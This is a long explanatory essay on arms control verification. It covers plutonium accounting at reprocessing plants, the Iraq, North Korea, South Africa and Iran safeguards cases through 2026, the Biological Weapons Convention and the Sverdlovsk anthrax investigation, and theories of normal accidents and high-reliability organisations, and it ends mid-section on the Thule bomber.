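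The nuclear material accounts of a large plant never balance perfectly. Plutonium powder sticks to the equipment, some of it goes out with the waste, and every measurement has some error. Inspectors call the gap between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", and they have to decide how big a gap is suspicious.

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, so the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 80 kg. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of years, they can set the alarm at an apparent loss of 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A real loss would have to be twice as large, about 264 kg or 33 significant quantities, to trigger that alarm 95% of the time. Removing one significant quantity (8 kg) would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

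This example resembles real plants. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that the physicist Marvin Miller calculated in 1990 that the detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant would be 246 kg. To reliably detect an 8 kg loss from the yearly accounts, the plant in the example would need to cut its measurement error from 1% to 0.03%.

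Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold instead. If they halved it to 66 kg, they would get a false alarm in about one in five years when nothing had been taken, and a loss would still have to reach nearly 200 kg before they had a 95% chance of detecting it. Lyman thinks more false alarms would be worth it, as they are in airport security. But *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) warns that operators who hear too many alarms may ignore them or switch off the system.

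Another remedy is to balance the books more often. In one week the example plant handles about 154 kg, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment. Operators therefore have to estimate much of the stock from outside the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, which is less accurate.

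Weekly accounts are also less effective against a thief who takes 150 grams at a time. If each week's error is independent, the errors partly cancel, and a loss spread over a year can be reliably detected once it reaches about 36 kg. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up, and the threshold goes back to 264 kg. This is another common-cause failure, because the 52 weekly checks share an instrument and so are not much better than one.

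Some of the gaps in real accounts have been large. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained amount had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Most of it was apparently stuck inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing that equipment before it could report, in 1996, that the gap was below 10 kg. In Britain, a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak was an accident, and the liquid stayed in the building. The plant's accountants noticed the first sign of it in March 2005, eight months after it began, while several of the safety instruments were not working. The accountants found a problem that the other systems had missed, but far too late to meet a one-month target.

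The agency replies that it does not rely on accounts alone. Nuclear Engineering International explains that seals and cameras help show that material has stayed in its container or followed its expected route. Someone who wanted to remove plutonium would have to evade these checks as well as the accounting. Random visits at short notice add to the risk of discovery. Kuperman and colleagues agree that these measures help, but point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and tanks for cameras or seals to cover.

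The critics' arithmetic is right, but it applies to few facilities. Kuperman and colleagues counted five commercial reprocessing plants in operation, mostly in countries that already had nuclear weapons. Most reactors use fuel in solid assemblies, which inspectors can count. Countries that wanted a bomb have usually made the material for it in undeclared plants, which accounting at declared plants would not find.

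### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and let inspectors visit its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. During the 1980s it also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. In practice, inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Roger Richter, who had worked for the IAEA, told Congress in 1981 that inspectors had to prepare themselves mentally to ignore signs of secret work in the buildings next door.

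The secret programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council made it accept searches anywhere. That June, inspectors chased and photographed a truck convoy while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying huge magnets for separating uranium isotopes. The United States had used this method of separation for the Hiroshima bomb and then given it up as inefficient. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to seize the highly enriched fuel from its declared reactors and make a bomb with it. The bombing of the reactor site interrupted the plan.

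The agency had checked the declared material but not whether the declaration was complete. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites and use intelligence from governments. The agency also began wiping surfaces to test for traces of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that sign it must tell the agency about their uranium mines, nuclear research and factories for enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit many more places, often at a day's notice. According to the IAEA's summary for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had brought the protocol into force by the end of that year. The agency concluded that in 75 of them all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use.

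When the agency has reached this conclusion about a country, it can reduce its checks at the declared plants, which saves money and rewards countries for accepting the protocol. But Kuperman and colleagues object that reducing checks depends on the agency finding every secret plant, and Lyman reports that the agency's own head of safeguards admitted the protocol could not ensure this. If the agency wrongly clears a country, it will also check the declared plants less, even though a secret plant could get its material from them.

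More access also puts honest countries' secrets at risk. In 2004 inspectors arrived at a Brazilian enrichment plant and found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil wanted to protect its centrifuge design, and Brazil and the IAEA took most of the year to agree on how inspectors could visit. The same fear of exposing secrets had limited inspections between the superpowers.

### North Korea and South Africa

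In the early 1990s, inspectors had to check whether two governments had declared all the fissile material their countries had already produced. The inspectors had not seen it being made, so they had to rely on records and samples.

North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium in 1992 and said it had separated all of it in a single campaign in 1990. IAEA chemists could test this because one plutonium isotope decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several campaigns. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had admitted, though the chemistry could not show how much more.

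In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The next year it froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

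The inspectors did their job by finding the discrepancy more than a decade before North Korea's nuclear test, but governments were still unable to prevent the test. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and a war would have exposed Seoul, the South Korean capital, to fire from thousands of guns.

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. Its government dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and did not disclose the bombs until 1993. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. At first, the estimates did not match the declared stock. The agency eventually concluded that it had no reason to think the declaration was incomplete, although officials had already destroyed most of the documents about the bombs. Inspectors also watched South Africa fill in the shafts it had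 dug for a nuclear test.

The two cases differed mostly in how far the government cooperated. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked and talk to the people who had run the programme, so they could follow up a discrepancy until they could explain it. Even then, they could not rule out a small hidden stock, because fifteen years of accounts are subject to the same uncertainty as one year's. South Africa's disarmament is good evidence that inspectors can confirm a decision to give up nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that inspections can cause one. The government had made the decision as apartheid and the wars on its borders were ending.

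### Iran after the strikes

Iran has been the hardest test of the safeguards system since North Korea. A deal with six powers limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% from 2015, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%, close to the 90% that bomb designers prefer. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing.

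The Straits Times reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that, just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the stock survives at one site, but it has not been able to check.

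In late June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, ended most of this progress. Since then, inspectors have had no access to any facility other than the Bushehr power plant, even those that were not bombed.

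On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new sanctions, so it was largely symbolic. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

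The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and suggested "incremental steps" towards resuming inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*). So as of early December 2026, nobody outside Iran had verified the stock for almost eighteen months, compared with the agency's target of one month for this kind of material.

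Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports a statement in which the lawmakers said that accepting maximum supervision had brought Iran no security and had served to identify targets. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that both wars began a day after an unfavourable finding by the IAEA. This doesn't show that the findings caused the attacks, which took far longer than a day to prepare. Iran also owed the agency answers about the undeclared sites long before anyone bombed it. But other governments will have noticed that Iran lost inspected nuclear facilities to bombing, while North Korea, which expelled the inspectors, still has its own.

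The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which should slow Iran down, but the agency can no longer state the size of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram, as it could before. In mid-November, Iran's parliament was still debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Iran leaves, its legal duty to accept inspections will lapse too.

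### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine do today. South Africa gave up its own bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

The gap between the number of nuclear states forecast and the number that emerged makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was. Kennedy was warning of a possibility, partly to win support for a test ban. Such forecasts mostly counted the countries that would be able to build a bomb, and many of those never tried. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders have ever wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept the cost and risk.

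Alliances explain why several governments that were tempted to build a bomb did not. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one but also had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards one in the 1970s, after they had signed the treaty, and stopped mainly because the United States threatened to withdraw support they could not do without. Sweden had no such ally but gave up its programme in the 1960s because it decided that a bomb would make it more of a target. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and opened their plants to each other's inspectors several years before either joined the treaty.

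The treaty did not by itself stop a determined government in any of these cases. But they are a poor sample for judging it, because its biggest effect may be on countries that never started a weapons programme. A government that can see its neighbour's reactors under inspection has less reason to want a bomb of its own. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join. That adjustment is hard to get right, since nobody can observe how much a government wanted a bomb before it signed.

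Lack of interest probably accounts for most of the gap between 25 and nine, because it applies to the most countries. American protection and pressure seem to have mattered most in the hard cases. The treaty reinforced both the lack of interest and the American efforts. It gave uninterested countries some assurance about their neighbours, and it gave the United States a rule to enforce that was not just its own preference. Nobody can reliably assign percentages to these causes, and they overlap too much for percentages to mean much.

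### If nuclear weapons were easy to make

All of this depended on the physics that makes fissile material hard to produce. A few governments could therefore watch a small number of places and control the sale of the equipment needed to produce it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make, and that anyone could release the energy of the atom by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not ban glass, metal and batteries, and they could not make people forget the method once it was public. If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that would be 800 people today. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not survive this without extreme surveillance, and that nobody before 1945 had good grounds to rule out such a method.

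If nuclear weapons could have been made from common materials, inspectors would have had nothing scarce to count and the safeguards system would probably have been useless, though this is only a thought experiment. But scarcity alone doesn't explain the real outcome. Fissile material was just as scarce in 1946, when the first attempt to control it failed, and scarcity did not stop Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Governments could control scarce material, but they still had to agree to do it.

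Technology has also made the material less scarce. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge covered a valley. A centrifuge plant that could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year might need only about 500 square metres and less than 100 kilowatts of power, according to an analysis by Miller that Cochran quotes. It would leak very little uranium for inspectors to detect, and it could be much smaller if it started with partly enriched uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and his network ran for years before governments broke it up in 2004.

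## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the poisons they produce, to spread disease. In 1972 governments agreed to ban these weapons completely but appointed no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nuclear inspectors count a scarce material that countries can make only in special plants, whereas biological weapons can be made with much the same equipment as vaccines or beer. The case helps to show how much of the success of nuclear control came from the nature of nuclear technology.

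### Nixon gives up the weapons

In 1969 the United States had a stock of biological weapons and no clear policy on them. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The review took more than six months and was the first in over 15 years. President Nixon announced the result on 25 November in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents. The United States would give up biological warfare, even in retaliation, and limit its biological research to defensive work such as immunisation. It promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first.

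Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also lost little by renouncing them, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His advisers worried that biological weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill as many people as nuclear weapons could, so a worldwide ban suited American interests.

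The United States did not let outsiders check that it had ended its biological weapons programme. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the secret order behind Nixon's announcement, Kissinger told a committee of American officials to review the remaining research every year.

### A ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war. The convention had 189 members in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

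The convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. It does not list forbidden organisms, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The planners of 1946 had wanted to spare inspectors from having to judge intentions in this way.

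The convention has no inspectors to make that judgement. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and many Western officials doubted that inspections could catch a secret biological programme. The United States had already decided to disarm, so it would give up nothing more by joining a treaty that nobody could check, and the treaty might restrain others. Nixon said that American intelligence agencies would watch what other countries did. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

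### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, and it started a much bigger programme around the time it signed the convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. One cause was that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists won support for modern genetics by telling the government that the research had military uses.

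Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products, ran part of the programme. That work gave it an innocent reason to have laboratories, production equipment and dangerous organisms. The defence ministry also ran its own institutes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has had. Its exact size is uncertain. A review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says it employed up to 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992. The quotation does not make clear whether that was the staff at one time or the total over the whole period. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for more than fifteen years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological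 Overview*.

Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the country's leaders made decisions. Accounts from former staff are therefore better evidence of what Biopreparat did than of why the government wanted the programme.

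### Tracing the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States. Several of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time but wanted more evidence.

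The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson finally got permission to bring a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. They interviewed relatives and survivors, read gravestones, and used autopsy notes that local pathologists had kept and a list of the dead that the government had used to compensate families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) gives details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

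Five victims who lived and worked in other parts of the city provided the best clue. All five had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home every evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they must have caught it during the day that week.

The team then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day. Sixty of the locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six patients had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

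Weather records from the airport gave the date. Between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April. During the rest of the month, it blew that way in fewer than 2% of the readings. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

Contaminated meat could hardly explain why the victims' locations lined up with the wind. Russian pathologists also published autopsy evidence showing that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. The case for a leak from Compound 19 is about as strong as it could be without the military's own records.

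The team traced the outbreak to a single compound but could not tell what the staff had been doing there. Officials at the site said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows. Outsiders therefore needed other evidence to show that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

### The admission of 1992

In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time. The head of his disarmament committee then publicly doubted that the infection had come from the site.

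That year Yeltsin also acknowledged that the country had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and ordered the programme to stop. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. They visited some civilian ones, but the arrangement broke down over access to military laboratories. According to Zilinskas, senior officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive since Vladimir Putin became president. The military institutes remain closed to outsiders, so nobody abroad can confirm that all the work ended.

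### What made biology harder to inspect

Jane Vaynman, who had worked with Andrew Coe on how inspections expose secrets, later worked with Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are harder to control than others. They identify two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, a treaty needs more intrusive inspections.

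The second variable, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector in a biotechnology company might learn secrets about products that have nothing to do with weapons, whereas one in a nuclear fuel plant learns mostly about nuclear fuel. High integration therefore makes governments less willing to allow the inspections that low distinguishability requires.

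| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | How widely people use it | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Easy | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check, later with inspections as well |
| Fissile material | Hard | Narrowly | Intrusive inspections of civilian plants |
| Warships | Easy | Widely | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
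| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | Hard | Widely | A ban without inspectors |

Missiles provide some of the best evidence for this account, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its weapons, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known pads. The United States could now tell them apart without inspectors, so it dropped the demand. Better relations and rough equality in numbers also helped, but they don't explain why inspections stopped being an obstacle.

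Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies and found that governments had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. Biotechnology is the exception, since governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe still treat it as support for their theory because the convention has such serious verification problems. That is reasonable if the theory is about agreements that countries can verify, but the theory can't explain why governments signed this one.

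Chemistry, like biology, is used in much of the civilian economy, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections of commercial plants. Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with nuclear technology because its military role is narrow, but they describe the military role of biological weapons as narrow too. Chemical arsenals are bulkier and harder to hide, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the chemical convention suggests that governments could have accepted more checks on biology than they did. The War on the Rocks essay on AI verification, which places AI chips between missiles and biology, likewise treats the technology as only one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

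### Why the protocol failed in 2001

In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would have let them check compliance. Governments would have declared certain facilities and accepted visits to them, and a member that suspected cheating could have requested an investigation. Supporters wanted any government considering cheating to be less confident that it could hide it, though they did not expect the protocol to catch every violation.

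*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that on 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. His main reasons were that the draft would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, USINFO text, 2001). The Arms Control Association reported that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

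The technical part of the American objection was sound. An inspector might find nothing wrong at a laboratory that had broken the treaty, or find alarming equipment at one that had complied. Mahley's two complaints, that the checks were too weak and that they revealed too much, can both be true of a technology that is widely used and whose peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart.

The protocol also faced political obstacles. American drug companies wanted to protect their trade secrets, and the government had secret biodefence projects that it did not want foreigners to examine. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, which the exporters refused. Some American experts thought this dispute would have blocked the talks even if the United States had stayed. The Acronym Institute reported suspicion among delegates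 that some countries had endorsed the draft to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it. The count of 50 may therefore overstate support for the final text.

The technical difficulties explain why no protocol could have offered the assurance that nuclear inspections do, but not why the United States refused to negotiate any binding protocol. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told Congress two weeks earlier that even a clearly imperfect protocol would make the country safer, according to the summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

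### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some of the oldest disputes remained. Members disagreed about export controls, and the United States questioned language about legally binding verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections at several recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

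The working group has one session left, on 7–11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that the group is due to report to a conference of all members in 2027. Even if it succeeds, inspections will be far off, because the draft mostly sets out what another working group would discuss about verification.

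At the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) replied that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the topic and offered little substance. The American position in August fits the sceptical view better. AI might help analysts sift declarations and trade records, but governments would still have to let someone collect information inside their laboratories, which they have refused to do.

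### Was the ban worth having?

The strongest evidence that the ban was worthless is that the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, broke it on a huge scale and never faced a penalty. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, also built biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa ran a secret programme while a full member.

CBW Events takes the opposite view. Many commentators had feared that biological weapons would become widespread, but they did not, and the paper gives the convention a major part of the credit. No government now admits to having such weapons, although several boast about their nuclear missiles.

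The convention probably deserves some of this credit, but less than its supporters give it. The stigma against biological weapons is older than the convention. In 1938 a Soviet marshal announced that his country was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy did so first, and according to Zilinskas the civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion. Many countries may also not have wanted weapons that were so hard to control. Nixon had ended the American programme before the convention, though the convention made his decision harder for later presidents to reverse. It also gave other governments a clear rule to cite when they confronted Soviet leaders about Biopreparat.

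Few countries built biological weapons even though nobody was inspecting for them, which is a reason not to give nuclear inspectors too much credit for the small number of nuclear states. Inspections had more effect on how quickly other countries learned of cheating. Chemists found the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration within about a year, but it took thirteen years to prove where the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from.

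## Single points of failure across the cases

Governments could try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological weapons had no comparable ingredient to control. Depending on a single safeguard or decision-maker can also be dangerous. At Goldsboro, one switch kept a hydrogen bomb from exploding, and the president alone can order the launch of every American nuclear missile.

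### Triggers, backstops and chokepoints

A system can depend on a single point in three ways. A trigger is a part or person whose failure alone is enough to cause a disaster. The American president is one, because a mad order could go out even if everything else worked. A backstop is a part or person whose success alone is enough to stop a disaster that has already begun, such as a duty officer who doubts that the missiles on the screen are real. A chokepoint is something through which governments exercise control, such as fissile material or a single international authority. The failure of a chokepoint causes no immediate disaster, but it may leave governments unable to prevent a later one.

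A system is safer with several safeguards. If Stanislav Petrov had believed the satellite warning in 1983, the generals above him might still have waited for radar confirmation. At Goldsboro, the arming switch was the only safeguard left once the aircraft had broken up, and its failure alone would have caused a nuclear explosion.

| Case | Single point | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
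| 1946 plan | The proposed Atomic Development Authority | Chokepoint | Never created |
| Locks and safe designs | The arming switch at Goldsboro | Backstop and trigger | Duplicated in new weapons |
| Launch authority | The US president | Trigger | Left |
| Launch authority | A submarine crew out of contact | Trigger | Removed on American missile submarines in 1997 |
| Launch authority | Perimeter's duty officers | Backstop | Left, as far as outsiders know |
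| False warnings | The faulty chip at NORAD | Trigger, but only of false alarms | Removed, by changing the test message |
| False warnings | The officer judging an alarm, such as Petrov | Backstop | Left, but with a second satellite to consult |
| Missile treaties | Satellites as the only way to check | Chokepoint | Duplicated with inspectors, who stopped work in 2020 |
| Missile treaties | Either government's consent | Chokepoint | Left |
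| Safeguards | Fissile material | Chokepoint | Left on purpose |
| Biological weapons ban | The Security Council, which hears complaints | Chokepoint | Left |

Engineers usually removed or duplicated a part after it had caused trouble. Governments mostly left in place the single points of failure that gave somebody power, such as the president's authority to launch and the veto in the Security Council. Governments want fissile material to remain a single point of failure for anyone trying to build a bomb, because a second way to make one would make the spread of nuclear weapons harder to prevent.

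### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties on which the argument depends. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its parts depend on each other so closely that trouble in one spreads rapidly to the rest.

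The early-warning system showed both properties on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. Operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Confused, they reported that a missile would hit Florida at 9:02 a.m. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of such incidents relies heavily on a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, adds that the overlapping radars that could have exposed the mistake were not working. The office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with other duties because of the crisis. NORAD's alert ended after 9:02 passed without an explosion. Each of these faults was minor, but nobody had planned for all of them happening at once.

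Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. Dying is normal, he wrote, but we only do it once. He concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley, led by the political scientist Todd LaPorte, started from the opposite observation, that some dangerous organisations had far fewer accidents than expected. The group spent time with air traffic controllers, a Californian power company and the crews of two aircraft carriers. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), researchers in this tradition found that in such organisations leaders put safety first, important functions had backups, the people closest to a danger could act on it, and everyone trained constantly and studied near misses.

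Dulac and her co-authors make the good objection that these organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could postpone flying in bad weather, whereas Strategic Air Command could not choose when a Soviet attack would come.

*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) explains that the Berkeley group deliberately chose organisations it already considered reliable. The group's research can therefore show what those organisations had in common, but not whether accident-prone ones had the same features. Perrow and Sagan had nearly the opposite problem, because they worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong.

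### Sagan's test

Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), although LaPorte denied that they competed. American nuclear forces had much of what the Berkeley researchers recommended, including generous budgets, strict discipline, constant training and layers of backup. If good organisation could prevent serious accidents anywhere, it should have prevented them there. Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many that nobody outside the military had known about.

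In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of the work, Sagan gives three reasons why safety has limits. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others soon follow. And people protect their own interests, which keeps the organisation from learning. The 1962 test tape illustrates the last problem. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate centre only after test data again appeared as a Soviet attack, seventeen years later.

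The missile crisis also weakened several safeguards at once. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews hurried to get the first Minuteman missiles ready and skipped the normal handover and safety checks. They had no guards to protect the launch equipment and codes in transit, so they put them all in the silo. For a time, one person there could have launched an armed missile.

Sagan's evidence strongly suggests that even a well-run organisation can come near a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the evidence supports Perrow, because something caught every error. Blair (2014) cites a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, and partly credits safety engineers with the fact that none fully detonated. Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, concludes that the military "performed with more success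 than we should have reasonably expected", though with less success than people had believed.

Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so a few decades without a catastrophe are compatible with both. A more useful difference is over backups, which the Berkeley researchers considered essential but Perrow and Sagan thought could make a system more dangerous.

### The bomber over Thule

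In 1961 Strategic Air Command began keeping a B-52 in the air near Thule, an American base in Greenland. A large radar there scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the command lost contact with the base, the crew could look down and report whether it had been destroyed or a cable had failed. The plane also carried hydrogen bombs, because it was part of the airborne alert.

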